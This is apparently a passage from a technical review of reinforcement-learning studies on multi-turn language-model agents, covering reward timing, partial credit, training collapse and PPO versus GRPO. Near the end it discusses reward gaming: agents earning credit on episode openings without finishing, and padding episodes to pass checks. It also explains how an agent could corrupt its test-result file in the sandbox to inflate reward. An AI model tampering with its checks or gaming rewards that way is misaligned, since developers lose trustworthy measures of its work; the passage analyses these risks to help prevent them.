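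It is less clear whether filtering by variation also prevents collapse. In another Sokoban comparison, one run kept the half of the tasks with the most variation and another kept the other half. The first reached a success rate of 44% and the second 29%, but neither fell below 1% at any point, which is the paper's criterion for collapse. Dropping half the tasks may therefore have been enough to prevent collapse, whichever half was dropped. Filters based on response length or entropy did not prevent it, but they probably dropped fewer tasks. Keeping 90% of the total variance left an average of 3.2 tasks out of eight, whereas keeping 90% of the total length would leave nearly all of them.

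Filtering can also do harm. It lowered success by 5 points in one setting with GRPO on Frozen Lake, where the tasks had similar amounts of variation. The advantage of filtering disappeared when the researchers made the ice slippery enough, because luck produced much of the variation.

This explanation doesn't require a long delay, because scores can be uniform whether a task takes one step or fifty. Reasoning became shorter in all eight settings that *RAGEN-2* examined, including Sokoban with and without filtering, so shorter reasoning is not by itself a sign of collapse.

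### A reward at every step that caused collapse

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) added a reward at every step to GRPO training on ALFWorld, which made training collapse. This suggests that scarce rewards are not the main problem.

Before each action, the agent predicted features of the next observation, such as its own location, and software checked the prediction. The agent received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its accuracy from one step to the next. These rewards largely cancel out over an episode, so they add or subtract at most 0.1 in total, while completing the chore earns 10.

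All eleven runs that kept both this reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed, across models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened, so they predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no chores. Runs with only the late reward and a small penalty for invalid actions did not collapse, although they also had many groups in which every episode failed.

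GRPO's division caused the collapse. When every episode in a group fails, most of the remaining differences in reward come from the small prediction rewards, and the division scales those differences up to full size, as in the cold-potato example. Making the prediction reward smaller therefore doesn't help. Wang tried multipliers of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the agents' final success rate was 1% or less each time. Removing only the division restored the success rate to the level of ordinary training.

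The division also limits where the formula in *RAGEN-2* applies, because the formula is for advantages that GRPO has not rescaled. Under standard GRPO, a more frequent reward can therefore harm training if it measures something other than progress.

### Collapse with the reward unchanged

In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a warm start by training it on successful episodes before reinforcement learning. With plain GRPO, the model then reached 83.9% on Sokoban. The model was much larger than the one in *RAGEN*, so this result can't be attributed to the warm start alone. On ALFWorld, where the researchers measured the warm start's effect separately, it added 20.7 points to the success rate.

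They then changed only how strictly training limits each update. Ordinary GRPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a certain distance since the agent generated the episode. Two looser methods, CISPO and SAPO, still push it further, but less strongly. On ALFWorld, both learned faster than GRPO at first, then collapsed at around iteration 130, with very large updates and many badly formatted actions.

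The researchers traced the collapse mainly to responses with a negative advantage that the model had already become much less likely to write. The looser methods kept lowering the probability of these responses. Leaving them out of the update raised success from 54.4% to 78.9% with CISPO and from 25.2% to 76.9% with SAPO. The rewards and their timing were the same in all these runs.

Removing the KL penalty delayed collapse in *RAGEN*, but adding it raised success on ALFWorld by 18.1 points in *ARLArena*. Both results may be right, since the models and starting points differed, but the conflict makes it hard to treat the penalty as a general cause of collapse.

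In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training also collapsed, even though the reward was immediate. The paper trained a model to predict what an environment would return after an agent's action, and a judge scored each prediction as soon as it was complete. Training collapsed quickly when several steps from one episode, which shared a long opening, were used as separate examples. The paper relates this collapse to the Echo Trap. Using only one step from each episode solved the problem.

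*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of search agents, lists further explanations from other groups. One is that successful and failed episodes share many searches, so penalizing the failures also suppresses useful actions. Another is an imbalance between positive and negative advantages when credit is coarse. Both explanations involve giving each episode a single score, so the reward may still contribute to collapse in some tasks. *Deep Research* describes a different cause, in which tool output unlike the model's earlier training data leads to malformed steps. Filtering out episodes with such steps stabilized training.

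### Larger models

These problems have also occurred in larger models. Wang's 8-billion-parameter agents collapsed when trained with the prediction reward, and reasoning shrank in two experiments with 7-billion-parameter models in *RAGEN-2*. In the original *RAGEN* experiments, larger models did much better on Bandit and WebShop but only slightly better on Sokoban and Frozen Lake.

*RAGEN-2* compares four model sizes on Sokoban. With PPO and no filtering, the best success rate was 3.3% with 0.5 billion parameters, 17.0% with 1.5 billion, 12.9% with 3 billion and 42.4% with 7 billion. Filtering added 22.9 percentage points for the 0.5-billion model and 4.9 for the 7-billion model. This suggests that larger models depend less on filtering, perhaps because they succeed more often from the start. But these are the highest rates at any point in training, so we can't tell from them whether an agent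 later collapsed.

The problem can also occur while the validation score is rising. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter software-repair agent whose validation score rose from 29.7% to 33.3%. Over the same period, its episodes grew from about 36 steps to 76, and the number of degenerate episodes rose from 23 to 194. The paper counts an episode as an Echo Trap if it exceeds 60 steps and earns no reward for correctness. The term therefore refers to long, repetitive episodes in this paper, whereas in *RAGEN* the reasoning became shorter.

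## Text adventures and software repair: changing how often and how finely reward is given

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether coarse or late rewards hold an agent back. They used text adventures and software repair, keeping each task the same and changing only the reward.

### A cooking game with more frequent rewards

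TextWorld is a program that generates text adventure games. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, types a command such as "open box", and reads what happened. In the game that Wang and Ammanabrolu used to test reward frequency, the agent has to find the right food item in a house and cook it. TextWorld's *A Simple Game* lists sparse, balanced and dense reward settings for this game. The sparse setting rewards the agent only for finishing, while the other two also reward progress.

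Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which finished 29% of the games before training, and tested it on 100 new games.

| Average number of steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

More frequent reward did not always raise PPO's success rate. The middle setting left the agent where it had started, 12 points below the run with the sparsest reward. With 100 test games, that gap is a little under two standard errors, so it could be luck. In the same setting, with identical rewards, RLOO scored 26 points higher than PPO, which is harder to dismiss. RLOO learned from those rewards, so they can't have been useless. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that developers should match the frequency of reward to the training method. They give only one figure per setting, though, and a second PPO run might have gone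 differently.

RLOO, like GRPO, normally uses only the total reward for each episode, regardless of when the rewards arrive. If Wang and Ammanabrolu used that form, RLOO's rise from 35% to 55% came from partial credit, not from earlier reward. PPO can also use the timing, yet its best result was only 3 points above RLOO's. A cleaner test of delay would have given PPO the sum of its frequent rewards at the end of each episode, but the paper doesn't include one.

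Rare success was probably not the main obstacle here, because the model already finished 29% of the games before training.

### Partial credit for software repair

SWE-Gym is a collection of real programming tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The agent gets a copy of the project and a description of the problem, and works through a command line until it submits its changes. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 90 tasks from five projects and tested it on 25 others. They compared four rewards:

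| Reward | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4% |
| 1 if all the project's tests pass, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of the project's tests passed | 22% |
| Score from tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Score from tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

Wang and Ammanabrolu call the reward for the share of tests passed "dense", but the agent still receives it only at the end. The increase from 4.2% to 22% is therefore evidence about coarse rewards and rare success, not about delay.

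The starting model can't have solved more than 4% of the tasks completely, because the results in the table, which the paper calls success rates, are average shares of tests passed. The software ran a group of four episodes for each task. At a success rate of 4%, at least 85% of these groups would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward. Training went through the 90 tasks 15 times, for a total of 1,350 groups. At the starting success rate, at most about 200 of them would have contained a success.

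The share-of-tests reward had another advantage because the researchers used the same measure to evaluate the agent. An agent can reach 22% by fixing about a fifth of the tasks completely, or by passing a few tests on most of them. The table doesn't distinguish these cases, though someone who needs a bug fixed would much prefer the complete fixes.

The sample is also small, at 25 test tasks. Each complete fix adds 4 points, so the gap between the two rewards based on real tests is equivalent to four or five complete fixes. That is about two standard errors even if the scores varied as much as possible, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

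The model judges, CodeRM-8B, a model for writing unit tests, and GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI, did not have the project's own tests. Each wrote a test suite and scored the agent's code with it. Tests based on a wrong reading of the bug report can reject a correct fix or accept a wrong one. Both judges did worse than real tests with partial credit, and Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend real tests wherever they exist. The better judge's lead over the all-or-nothing reward is little more than one task, too small to show that a judge with partial credit beats a strict but accurate check.

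### Changes that helped without touching the reward

Delay does not appear to be the main obstacle in software repair. If it were, letting the agent take more steps should make training harder, but it made training work. With a limit of 10 tool calls, the agent's score was 3% both before and after training. With 25 calls, training raised it from 4% to 18%, and with 40 calls from 4% to 22%. The untrained model gained almost nothing from the extra calls, so the agent must have learned to use them during training.

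Wang and Ammanabrolu also doubled the text limit from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens, so either change could be responsible. DeepSeek trained its model on mathematics answers of up to 32,768 tokens, much longer than even the longest of these episodes.

A similar pattern appeared in a TextWorld game that takes four steps to win. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO reached 55% with a limit of six steps, 73% with eight, 80% with 12 and 88% with 16. The researchers describe this as levelling off after eight steps, although the model gained another 15 percentage points between eight and 16.

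These results may arise partly because agents learn to correct their mistakes, which takes extra steps. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and compared its actions with those of the untrained model in the same situations. The trained model chose better in only 42.8% of situations on Frozen Lake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move, and in 46.8% on a multi-step coding task.

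The researchers then inserted a wrong action and looked at the action that followed. The trained model now chose better 65.7% of the time on Frozen Lake and 67.3% on the coding task. Starting from these errors, it completed 51.3% of the Frozen Lake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. During training on the coding task, the final score rose by 0.33 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.10.

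With a single reward at the end, the agent therefore learned to reach the goal but not to make fewer mistakes on the way. This limit of coarse credit matters if the agent has few steps or can't undo an error. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the step limit, much of the trained model's advantage disappeared. Exact step-level rewards and GiGPO both largely prevented this on Frozen Lake. On BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark with no exact way to score a step, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO under tight limits.

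Demonstrations also made success less rare. Wang and Ammanabrolu first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 solved TextWorld games, then trained it with PPO on 400 more. It reached 85% on the four-step game, nearly matching the 88% of a model trained on 5,000 games without demonstrations. On a larger game that neither model had trained on, the model given demonstrations reached 59% and the other 12%. Most of that difference came from the demonstrations, since the model given them already scored 53% before PPO began.

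The demonstrations had to come from the same environment as the later training. When the researchers prepared an agent for TextWorld with ALFWorld demonstrations, or the other way round, training quickly collapsed. They think the habits the agent had learned in one environment conflicted with what the other required.

### PPO, RLOO and GRPO in different hands

Wang and Ammanabrolu also compared training methods on two TextWorld games. The smaller has two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution. In one example, the agent takes a keycard from a case, unlocks a chest with it, opens the chest and takes out a calendar. The larger game has four rooms, six objects and an eight-step solution.

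| Game and model size | Before training | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step game, 1.5B | 15% | 88% | 51% | 18% |
| Eight-step game, 1.5B | 1% | 59% | 0% | 2% |
| Four-step game, 7B | 65% | 98% | 97% | 79% |
| Eight-step game, 7B | 28% | 72% | 47% | 36% |

PPO did best in every row, and GRPO barely improved the smaller model. The first row may overstate PPO's result, because elsewhere the paper reports 88% for a limit of 16 steps, while the 15% before training matches a limit of 12. With 12 steps, PPO reached 80%, still far ahead.

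In the GiGPO experiments on ALFWorld, by contrast, GRPO beat PPO by 72.8% to 54.4% with a model of the same size. Both environments use typed commands and reward the agent for completing a task in several steps, so the reversed ranking is surprising.

Coarse credit alone can't explain GRPO's poor results. RLOO's credit is just as coarse, yet RLOO reached 97% with the larger model on the four-step game, compared with 79% for GRPO. Rare success can't explain that gap either, because the model started with a 65% success rate. At that rate, about four in five groups of four attempts contain both successes and failures, if the games are equally hard.

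The settings are a more likely explanation. Wang and Ammanabrolu tuned settings only for PPO, using the smaller model on the four-step game. After 30 passes through the training games, the eight combinations they list had success rates between 43% and 90%, and they left out others that did much worse. GRPO might have improved just as much from similar tuning. Their appendix gives GRPO settings only for the software agent, which used four episodes per task and a batch size of 16, compared with 256 for PPO and RLOO. If they used similar settings in TextWorld, GRPO's averages were noisy and each update used few tasks.

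Batch size alone can change which method performs better. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO at many batch sizes on simulated control tasks, short mathematics problems and long terminal tasks. GRPO overtook PPO in many settings once the batch was large enough, but the batch size needed varied widely. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, GRPO took the lead at a batch size of 16 in some settings and about 4,000 in another. In one setting, PPO was still ahead at the largest batch tested.

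The length of training may matter too, because a critic needs training before its estimates are useful. The TextWorld comparison ran for 150 passes through 5,000 games, or about 750,000 episodes, while the ALFWorld agents trained for 150 iterations of 128 episodes, or 19,200 episodes. A critic that was still inaccurate after 19,200 episodes might have become useful with as much training as in TextWorld.

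The critics' prompts also differed, containing the whole episode so far in TextWorld but going back only two steps in ALFWorld. The chance of success will be harder to estimate if the prompt doesn't show which cupboards the agent has already searched.

The best evidence that PPO's critic helps comes from the eight-step game, where PPO beat RLOO by 25 points with the larger model and 59 with the smaller. Both methods used the same batch size, and RLOO had done almost as well as PPO on the shorter game with the larger model. Finer credit plausibly matters more as the solution gets longer, though PPO was still better tuned.

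Neither PPO nor GRPO is reliably better for agents across different groups' experiments. In *Turn-PPO* (2025), PPO either matched GRPO on WebShop and Sokoban or stabilised training that had crashed with GRPO. Estimating one advantage for each step, instead of each token, improved PPO in most cases. A comparison in which the researchers tuned only one of the two methods is weak evidence about credit assignment.

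### The same reward at the end or along the way

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released in May 2025) came closer to testing delay by itself. It compared an outcome reward with two ways of adding rewards for progress. One gave the sum of all the rewards at the end, and the other gave each progress reward at the step where the agent earned it. Comparing the outcome reward with the summed reward tests the value of partial credit, and comparing the summed reward with step-level rewards tests the value of timing.

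| Task and method | Outcome only | Lump sum | Step-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer (GRPO) | 0% | 33.5% | 50.1% |
| Up to four steps of search and answering (PPO) | 43.2% | 42.9% | 44.7% |
| Sokoban (PPO) | 38.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question. It received a reward of 0.2 for a search command that worked and 0.5 for results that contained the right answer, plus rewards for the final answer and its format.

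Four episodes, one for each combination of a good or bad search with a right or wrong answer, illustrate the value of separating these rewards. If a good search and a right answer each earn 1 point, the episodes' total rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The episode with a good search and a wrong answer gets the average score, so GRPO neither reinforces its search nor discourages its answer. When GRPO compares the two rewards separately, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1. The search gets +1 for its own quality, plus some or all of the −1 from the answer it led to.

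This separation raised the share of exactly correct answers by 16.6 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from a change in weighting, because the method divides each part by its own standard deviation. The smaller search rewards therefore count for about as much as the final result, whereas they count for less in the lump sum.

The 0% result for the outcome reward shouldn't be used to measure the harm from delay, because something else must have gone wrong in those runs. The untrained model answered 4.7% of questions correctly, and training made it worse. It stopped making valid searches and rarely used the required format. At the starting rate, with 21 episodes per question, about 64% of groups would have contained a correct answer, so there were successes to learn from, and the reward was only two steps away.

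This version of GRPO is also impractical for long tasks. To compare actions fairly, it samples a full group of continuations from every state it reaches, so each additional step multiplies the number of episodes by the group size. With groups of eight, a two-step task needs eight episodes and a five-step task needs 4,096.

PPO doesn't have this problem, because the software can attach each reward to the last token of the step that earned it. In the second task, a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each search on its format and on whether it found useful information, and deducted more as the number of searches grew. Across seven sets of questions, this raised accuracy by 1.5 points over the outcome reward. The lump-sum result is 1.8 points lower than the step-level one, but Wei and colleagues took the lump-sum figure from another paper that used different progress rewards, so the two results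 differ in more than timing.

Delaying the reward should have only a small effect with PPO. Once the search results are in the prompt, the critic's prediction can include the part of the final reward that the agent has already secured. PPO measures the advantage of later tokens against that prediction, so an accurate critic largely removes the effect of the delay.

Step-level rewards made a bigger difference to stability. In five runs with each reward, PPO with step-level rewards kept improving, while the others fluctuated and sometimes got worse, especially on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. But the judge also rewarded correct formatting, which the outcome reward didn't. The finished agent formatted 99.9% of its responses correctly, compared with 89.5% under the outcome reward. Without the deduction for extra searches, the number of searches became erratic and accuracy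 suffered. Part of the improvement in stability may therefore have come from what the judge rewarded rather than from the timing of the rewards.

Sokoban provides the clearest evidence for timing. A 3-billion-parameter model that works from images had three steps, with up to three moves in each, to solve a puzzle that needed at least five moves. Giving partial credit all at once added 12.5 points, and giving it at each step added another 14.8. The published rates are all consistent with a test set of 128 puzzles, which would make the second gain about 2.4 standard errors. The timing of the reward seems to have mattered even with a critic and a delay of at most three steps.

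GRPO did far worse in the same test, scoring 7.8% with the outcome reward and 25.8% with the lump sum. Yet in the GiGPO experiments, GRPO reached 67.1% on Sokoban with a model of the same size, which is higher than any result here. The limits on steps and moves probably explain much of this gap. The gap is another reason not to conclude too much from a weak GRPO baseline.

Step-level rewards did not always help. Wei and colleagues also tried splitting each search episode into separate training examples, one for each step. Accuracy was then 29.3% with step-level rewards and 33.5% with only the outcome reward. The agents trained with step-level rewards often earned high scores for individual steps but answered fewer questions correctly. Two other search agents with step-level rewards, StepSearch and PPR, reached 37.3% and 39.3%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary PPO with an outcome reward. Their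 training differed in other ways, but the step-level rewards were evidently not enough to offset those differences.

### Tasks without a reliable checker

The judge that scored the searches had the correct answer in its prompt, so it could check whether a search had found it. Many tasks have no reference answer. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-billion-parameter model to write small web applications, which can meet a request in many ways. A language model read the code and judged it against a list of requirements, such as a panel opening when the user clicks a button.

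The model writes each application in a single response, so the experiment is about coarse rewards and credit within a response, not delay between steps. The results closely resemble those from software repair:

| Feedback during training | Applications that passed |
|---|---|
| None (after supervised training) | 26.85% |
| 1 if the application meets every requirement, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Partial credit | 33.00% |
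| Partial credit, with stronger updates to selected parts of the code | 41.25% |

The partial-credit reward was 0 for code with format or source errors, 0.1 for code that would fail when run, and 0.2 to 1 for a working application, depending on which requirements it met. As in SWE-Gym, the model learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, and partial credit helped.

The largest gain came from using the judge to locate errors as well as to score the result. If an application scored below its group's average, the code that the judge identified as the cause of a fault received three times the penalty given to unrelated code. If it scored above average, the code in which the judge found no fault received slightly more reinforcement.

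The judge's assessments of code were less useful without the comparison between applications. When Jin and colleagues penalised all faulty code, even in the better applications, the pass rate fell from 41.25% to 37%. The full method also raised the score on a second benchmark, which uses a different scoring system, from 71.71 to 76.19, so the model had not merely learned to score well with its own judge. But the model got worse at one of the six types of application in the main benchmark, practical tools, where the pass rate fell from 31.58% to 24.14%.

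## Terminal and research tasks that run to hundreds of steps

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) used partial credit on a much larger scale than Wang and Ammanabrolu did. Its agent, also called T1, types commands into a Linux terminal and can take more than 300 steps in an episode. The agent is a version of Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active for any one token.

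One of its test tasks is to build an old version of POV-Ray, a graphics program whose source code is no longer on the usual download site. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote that it should look for another source but kept retrying failed downloads until it had used all 100 steps. After training, it found the files on another site and finished in 65 steps. In another task, both versions of the model wrote a correct program, but the earlier version failed only because it left a test file in the folder. The trained version deleted its test file.

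### Three runs on three sets of tasks

Tencent's main test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks and counts only complete solutions. The base model solved 43.8% of them. A second version, trained on successful demonstrations, solved 49.4%. Yang and colleagues then did three reinforcement learning runs with PPO:

| Starting model | Training tasks | Reward | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (43.8%) | TMax-15k | All or nothing | 47.2% |
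| Supervised model (49.4%) | RST-38k | Number of checks passed | 59.9% |
| Supervised model (49.4%) | T1-15k | Number of checks passed | 64.0% |

The first run gained 3.4 points, or three tasks, which is about as much as a single model's score varied across repeated tests. The third gained 14.6 points, or 13 tasks. The reward was only one of several differences between the runs, so the contrast is weaker evidence for partial credit than it looks.

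The tests in TMax-15k, a public collection, report only whether the whole task passed, so the first run could not have used partial credit. For the later runs, Tencent generated tasks with a separate result for each check. The first run also began with an untrained critic, lacked a fix for differences between the software that runs the model and the software that trains it, and did not start from the supervised model. Its failure to reach 49.4% therefore doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward would have added nothing to supervised training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of the reward would require an all-or-nothing run matched on the other factors.

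Most of the improvement over the supervised model evidently did not depend on auditing the training tasks for quality. The 15,000 tasks in T1-15k had been audited, while the 37,484 in RST-38k had not. After 70 iterations, the two runs scored 61.8% and 59.9%, a gap of less than two tasks. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, a separate test with partial credit, they scored 25.5 and 25.4.

The 64.0% figure may also be somewhat too high, because it is the best of the scores Tencent measured every ten iterations on the same 89 tasks. The score was 56.2% after ten iterations, stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% from iteration 20 to 60, and peaked at iteration 110.

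The step limits are a bigger concern. The published test settings allow at most 60 steps per episode, but a later analysis reports averages of 94.4 steps for T1 and 31.5 for the supervised model, and mentions a limit of 500. In the two examples above, T1 was allowed 500 steps and the supervised model only 100, though T1 finished both within 100. If the headline scores come from runs with these unequal limits, some of the 14.6 points may be due to the extra steps.

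Reinforcement learning improved the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score mostly through tasks of medium difficulty, where it rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest group the score rose only from 30% to 33%, even though partial credit should help most on tasks that the model almost never completes. The gain was larger than this on Terminal-Bench Hard, a separate set of 100 difficult tasks, where the score rose from 28.3% to 38.0%.

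### Counting the checks that pass

For an episode in which P checks pass, T1's reward is

R = P / 20

Yang and colleagues based the reward on the number of checks passed rather than the share. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a long task and 2 of 4 on a short one would both give a share of 0.5, although the first probably took much more work. Using the number gives rewards of 0.5 and 0.1. This assumes that each check represents a similar amount of work, which was an aim in generating the tasks but isn't guaranteed.

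The reward divides the number of checks passed by 20, which is close to the 90th percentile of checks per task. The median is four, so on half the tasks a perfect solution earns at most 0.2. There is no bonus for completing a task, so an agent that passes five of 20 checks earns more than one that fully solves a four-check task.

As in SWE-Gym, the reward is graded but still comes at the end. It arrives with the last token, and PPO uses λ = 1 with no discount, which gives each token the advantage

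Aₜ = P/20 − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic predicts that an agent will pass six checks, for a reward of 0.3. Halfway through, the agent repairs a build script and the critic's prediction rises to ten checks, or 0.5. If ten checks pass, the tokens that made the repair get an advantage of +0.2 and the later tokens get zero, so the later steps receive no credit for the repair. But all the tokens before the repair also get about +0.2, including any that issued useless commands. If the prediction doesn't rise after the repair, the later tokens get +0.2 too.

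The critic therefore has to be reasonably accurate. Yang and colleagues trained it in advance on episodes from TMax-15k and measured its accuracy by explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return)

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the same value scores 0. The untrained critic in the first run started at −33.6, so the variance of its errors was more than 34 times that of the returns, and using it as a baseline added noise. Its score was below zero in 30 of the 58 measurements. The critic trained in advance never scored below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

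These figures don't show how well the critic identified useful steps. The maximum reward varies from 0.2 for a task with four checks to more than 1 for a task with over 20, so a critic could explain much of the variance by estimating the number of checks from the instructions, without knowing whether any command helped. The two critics also had different rewards to predict, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of advance training.

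A more accurate critic did not always produce a better agent. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, a higher learning rate for the critic brought its explained variance above zero by iteration 30 instead of iteration 50, but the agent's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tasks and their tests limited the agent, since a critic can't reveal partial progress that the reward doesn't measure.

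### What Tencent tried that failed

They also trained with GRPO on T1-15k, with the same graded reward. The agent solved 51.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 after 10 iterations and again after 20, and its training reward showed no upward trend. They attribute the lack of improvement to GRPO's coarse credit assignment and to groups in which all episodes get the same score, though a graded reward should make such groups less common. They also point out that GRPO has to repeat each task, so 512 episodes in groups of eight would cover only 64 tasks per iteration, while PPO could use a different task for each episode.

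But this trial was short. PPO was only four tasks ahead after ten iterations, and its score then barely changed until iteration 70. Two scores from the first 20 iterations aren't enough to tell how GRPO would have scored with more training.

*T1* says it will describe two changes to the reward that failed, but it clearly describes only one failure, that of a penalty for long episodes. The penalty should have shortened episodes, but their length grew without limit, past 50 steps. Yang and colleagues do not explain why. They had earlier tried a reward based on the share of checks passed, which gave an incomplete solution at most 0.4, but they report no results for it.

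One failure came from a wrong software setting, not from the reward. When an episode becomes too long for the model to read at once, the software prompts the model to summarise its work so far. In one run, the wrong setting made 98.3% of the full summaries fail, which left the agent with only a short fragment of its history. The agent repeated work it had already finished, and the average episode grew from 22 steps to 30. Someone looking only at episode length might have blamed the reward and added a penalty, which would not have restored the agent's memory.

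The software also discarded some of the episodes that partial credit was meant to make useful. In each iteration, it started about 560 episodes, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest before scoring them, so that a few slow ones would not hold up training. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so the cancelled episodes came disproportionately from them, and the model learned nothing from any partial progress in those episodes.

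Although T1 can take hundreds of steps, its training episodes were usually much shorter. The average episode grew from 10.4 steps to about 21, and from 11,500 tokens to about 18,000. That is fewer steps than a full ALFWorld episode and fewer tokens than DeepSeek-R1 writes on a hard mathematics problem. T1 is therefore better evidence about rare success and coarse rewards than about delays of several hundred steps.

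### Office work with few complete successes

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on office work for the company Surge AI. Their 363 training tasks involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files and websites, often several in one task. A successful episode usually takes 30 to 40 steps and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. At the end, a program checks the resulting files against a list of criteria.

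The model completed only 16.8% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. At that rate, at least 69% of groups of eight episodes would contain no complete success. When Mehta and colleagues used a more generous reward, the model scored above zero at least once in four attempts on 82.7% of tasks.

But an agent could earn that score without making progress on the task. If an episode met fewer than half of the criteria, its reward was either the share of criteria met or a minimum reward for effort, whichever was larger. The minimum was the sum of 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using several different tools, so an agent could earn 0.4 without meeting any criterion.

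The minimum reward for effort also hides some progress. Once an agent has earned the full 0.4 for effort, it gets the same reward whether it meets none of ten criteria or four. If all eight episodes in a group fall in that range, the group provides no training signal. The share of tasks with a nonzero reward therefore overstates how many tasks the model could learn from. The minimum reward may still have helped early on, by encouraging an agent that gave up quickly to start using its tools.

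Mehta and colleagues judged that an all-or-nothing reward was too sparse for the untrained model, so they also gave it a warm start. A stronger model, Kimi K2.6, attempted the same 363 tasks, and they trained on 3,000 of its episodes that had scored above 0.9. Reinforcement learning followed, with eight episodes per task. It used group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that limits the size of updates for a whole response instead of for each token. The table compares the base model with the result of both stages:

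| Test | Base model | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 40 similar office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (work with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (tool calls) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The agent improved on software tasks even though none of its training tasks involved software engineering. It also ran a formal test in 73.3% of SWE-Bench Pro episodes, up from 37.5%, and added 112 lines of code on average, down from 416, although training did not explicitly reward either change.

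Mehta and colleagues report scores only for the base model and the final one, so we can't tell how much of this came from reinforcement learning. Kimi's demonstrations may already have taught the agent to check its work. The results do show that a warm start followed by a graded reward can work on tasks the model rarely completes. The team trained only once, so the differences between benchmarks may partly be luck.

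### Earning partial credit without finishing

Partial credit creates new ways to earn reward without doing what the developer wanted. Mehta and colleagues first used a reward that scored partial episodes as well as complete ones, and the model learned to do well on the openings that earned reward instead of completing the task. They went back to one reward for the whole episode, even though step-level reward would have arrived sooner, because it had made finishing less important.

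An agent may prolong an episode only to pass a few more checks. Yang and colleagues at Tencent saw episodes grow uncontrollably in this way with the 27-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, episode length, which they monitored closely, levelled off at about 21 steps, so they trained without a length penalty.

Their main protection was to choose tasks that are hard to exploit. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, audited the tasks and rejected those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, or tests too weak to show that the goal had been met. Weak tests are especially dangerous with partial credit. If nine of ten tests check a file's format and only one checks its contents, an agent can earn 90% of the reward with a well-formatted file of nonsense.

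The audit first accepted 5,902 tasks, judged 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. Tencent then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. The first audit's counts add up to 15,000, the size of the final training set, so it is unclear how many of the rejected tasks Tencent removed.

The fixed divisor also prevents one form of manipulation. If the software had divided each reward by the highest count in the batch, one extreme episode could have changed the reward for all the others. Tencent also shuffled the tasks, which were stored in order of quality. Otherwise the critic would have had to predict rewards for steadily worse tasks as training went on.

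None of this stops an agent from interfering with the tests. They run in a sandbox that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering. The reward rule also creates a reason to tamper. If the list of check results is missing or unreadable, a solved task earns 1 and an unsolved one 0. An agent that solved a task with four checks and then damaged the list would earn 1 instead of 0.2. Yang and colleagues don't report that T1 did this, but they plan to make the test files read-only and verify that they are unchanged.

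T1's average training reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 iterations and then hardly changed, but its best benchmark scores came later. Yang and colleagues infer that the agent was passing different checks rather than more checks. If so, it may have been completing more tasks without earning more reward, which is the opposite of gaming the reward. Chance variation between the tested versions could also explain part of the late rise in benchmark scores.

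### Raising the limit in stages

In long tasks, a reward given only at the end can take hours to arrive. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, which can take more than 12 hours. A judge model then grades the code against a detailed list of requirements. Waiting for complete attempts would limit training to about two updates a day.

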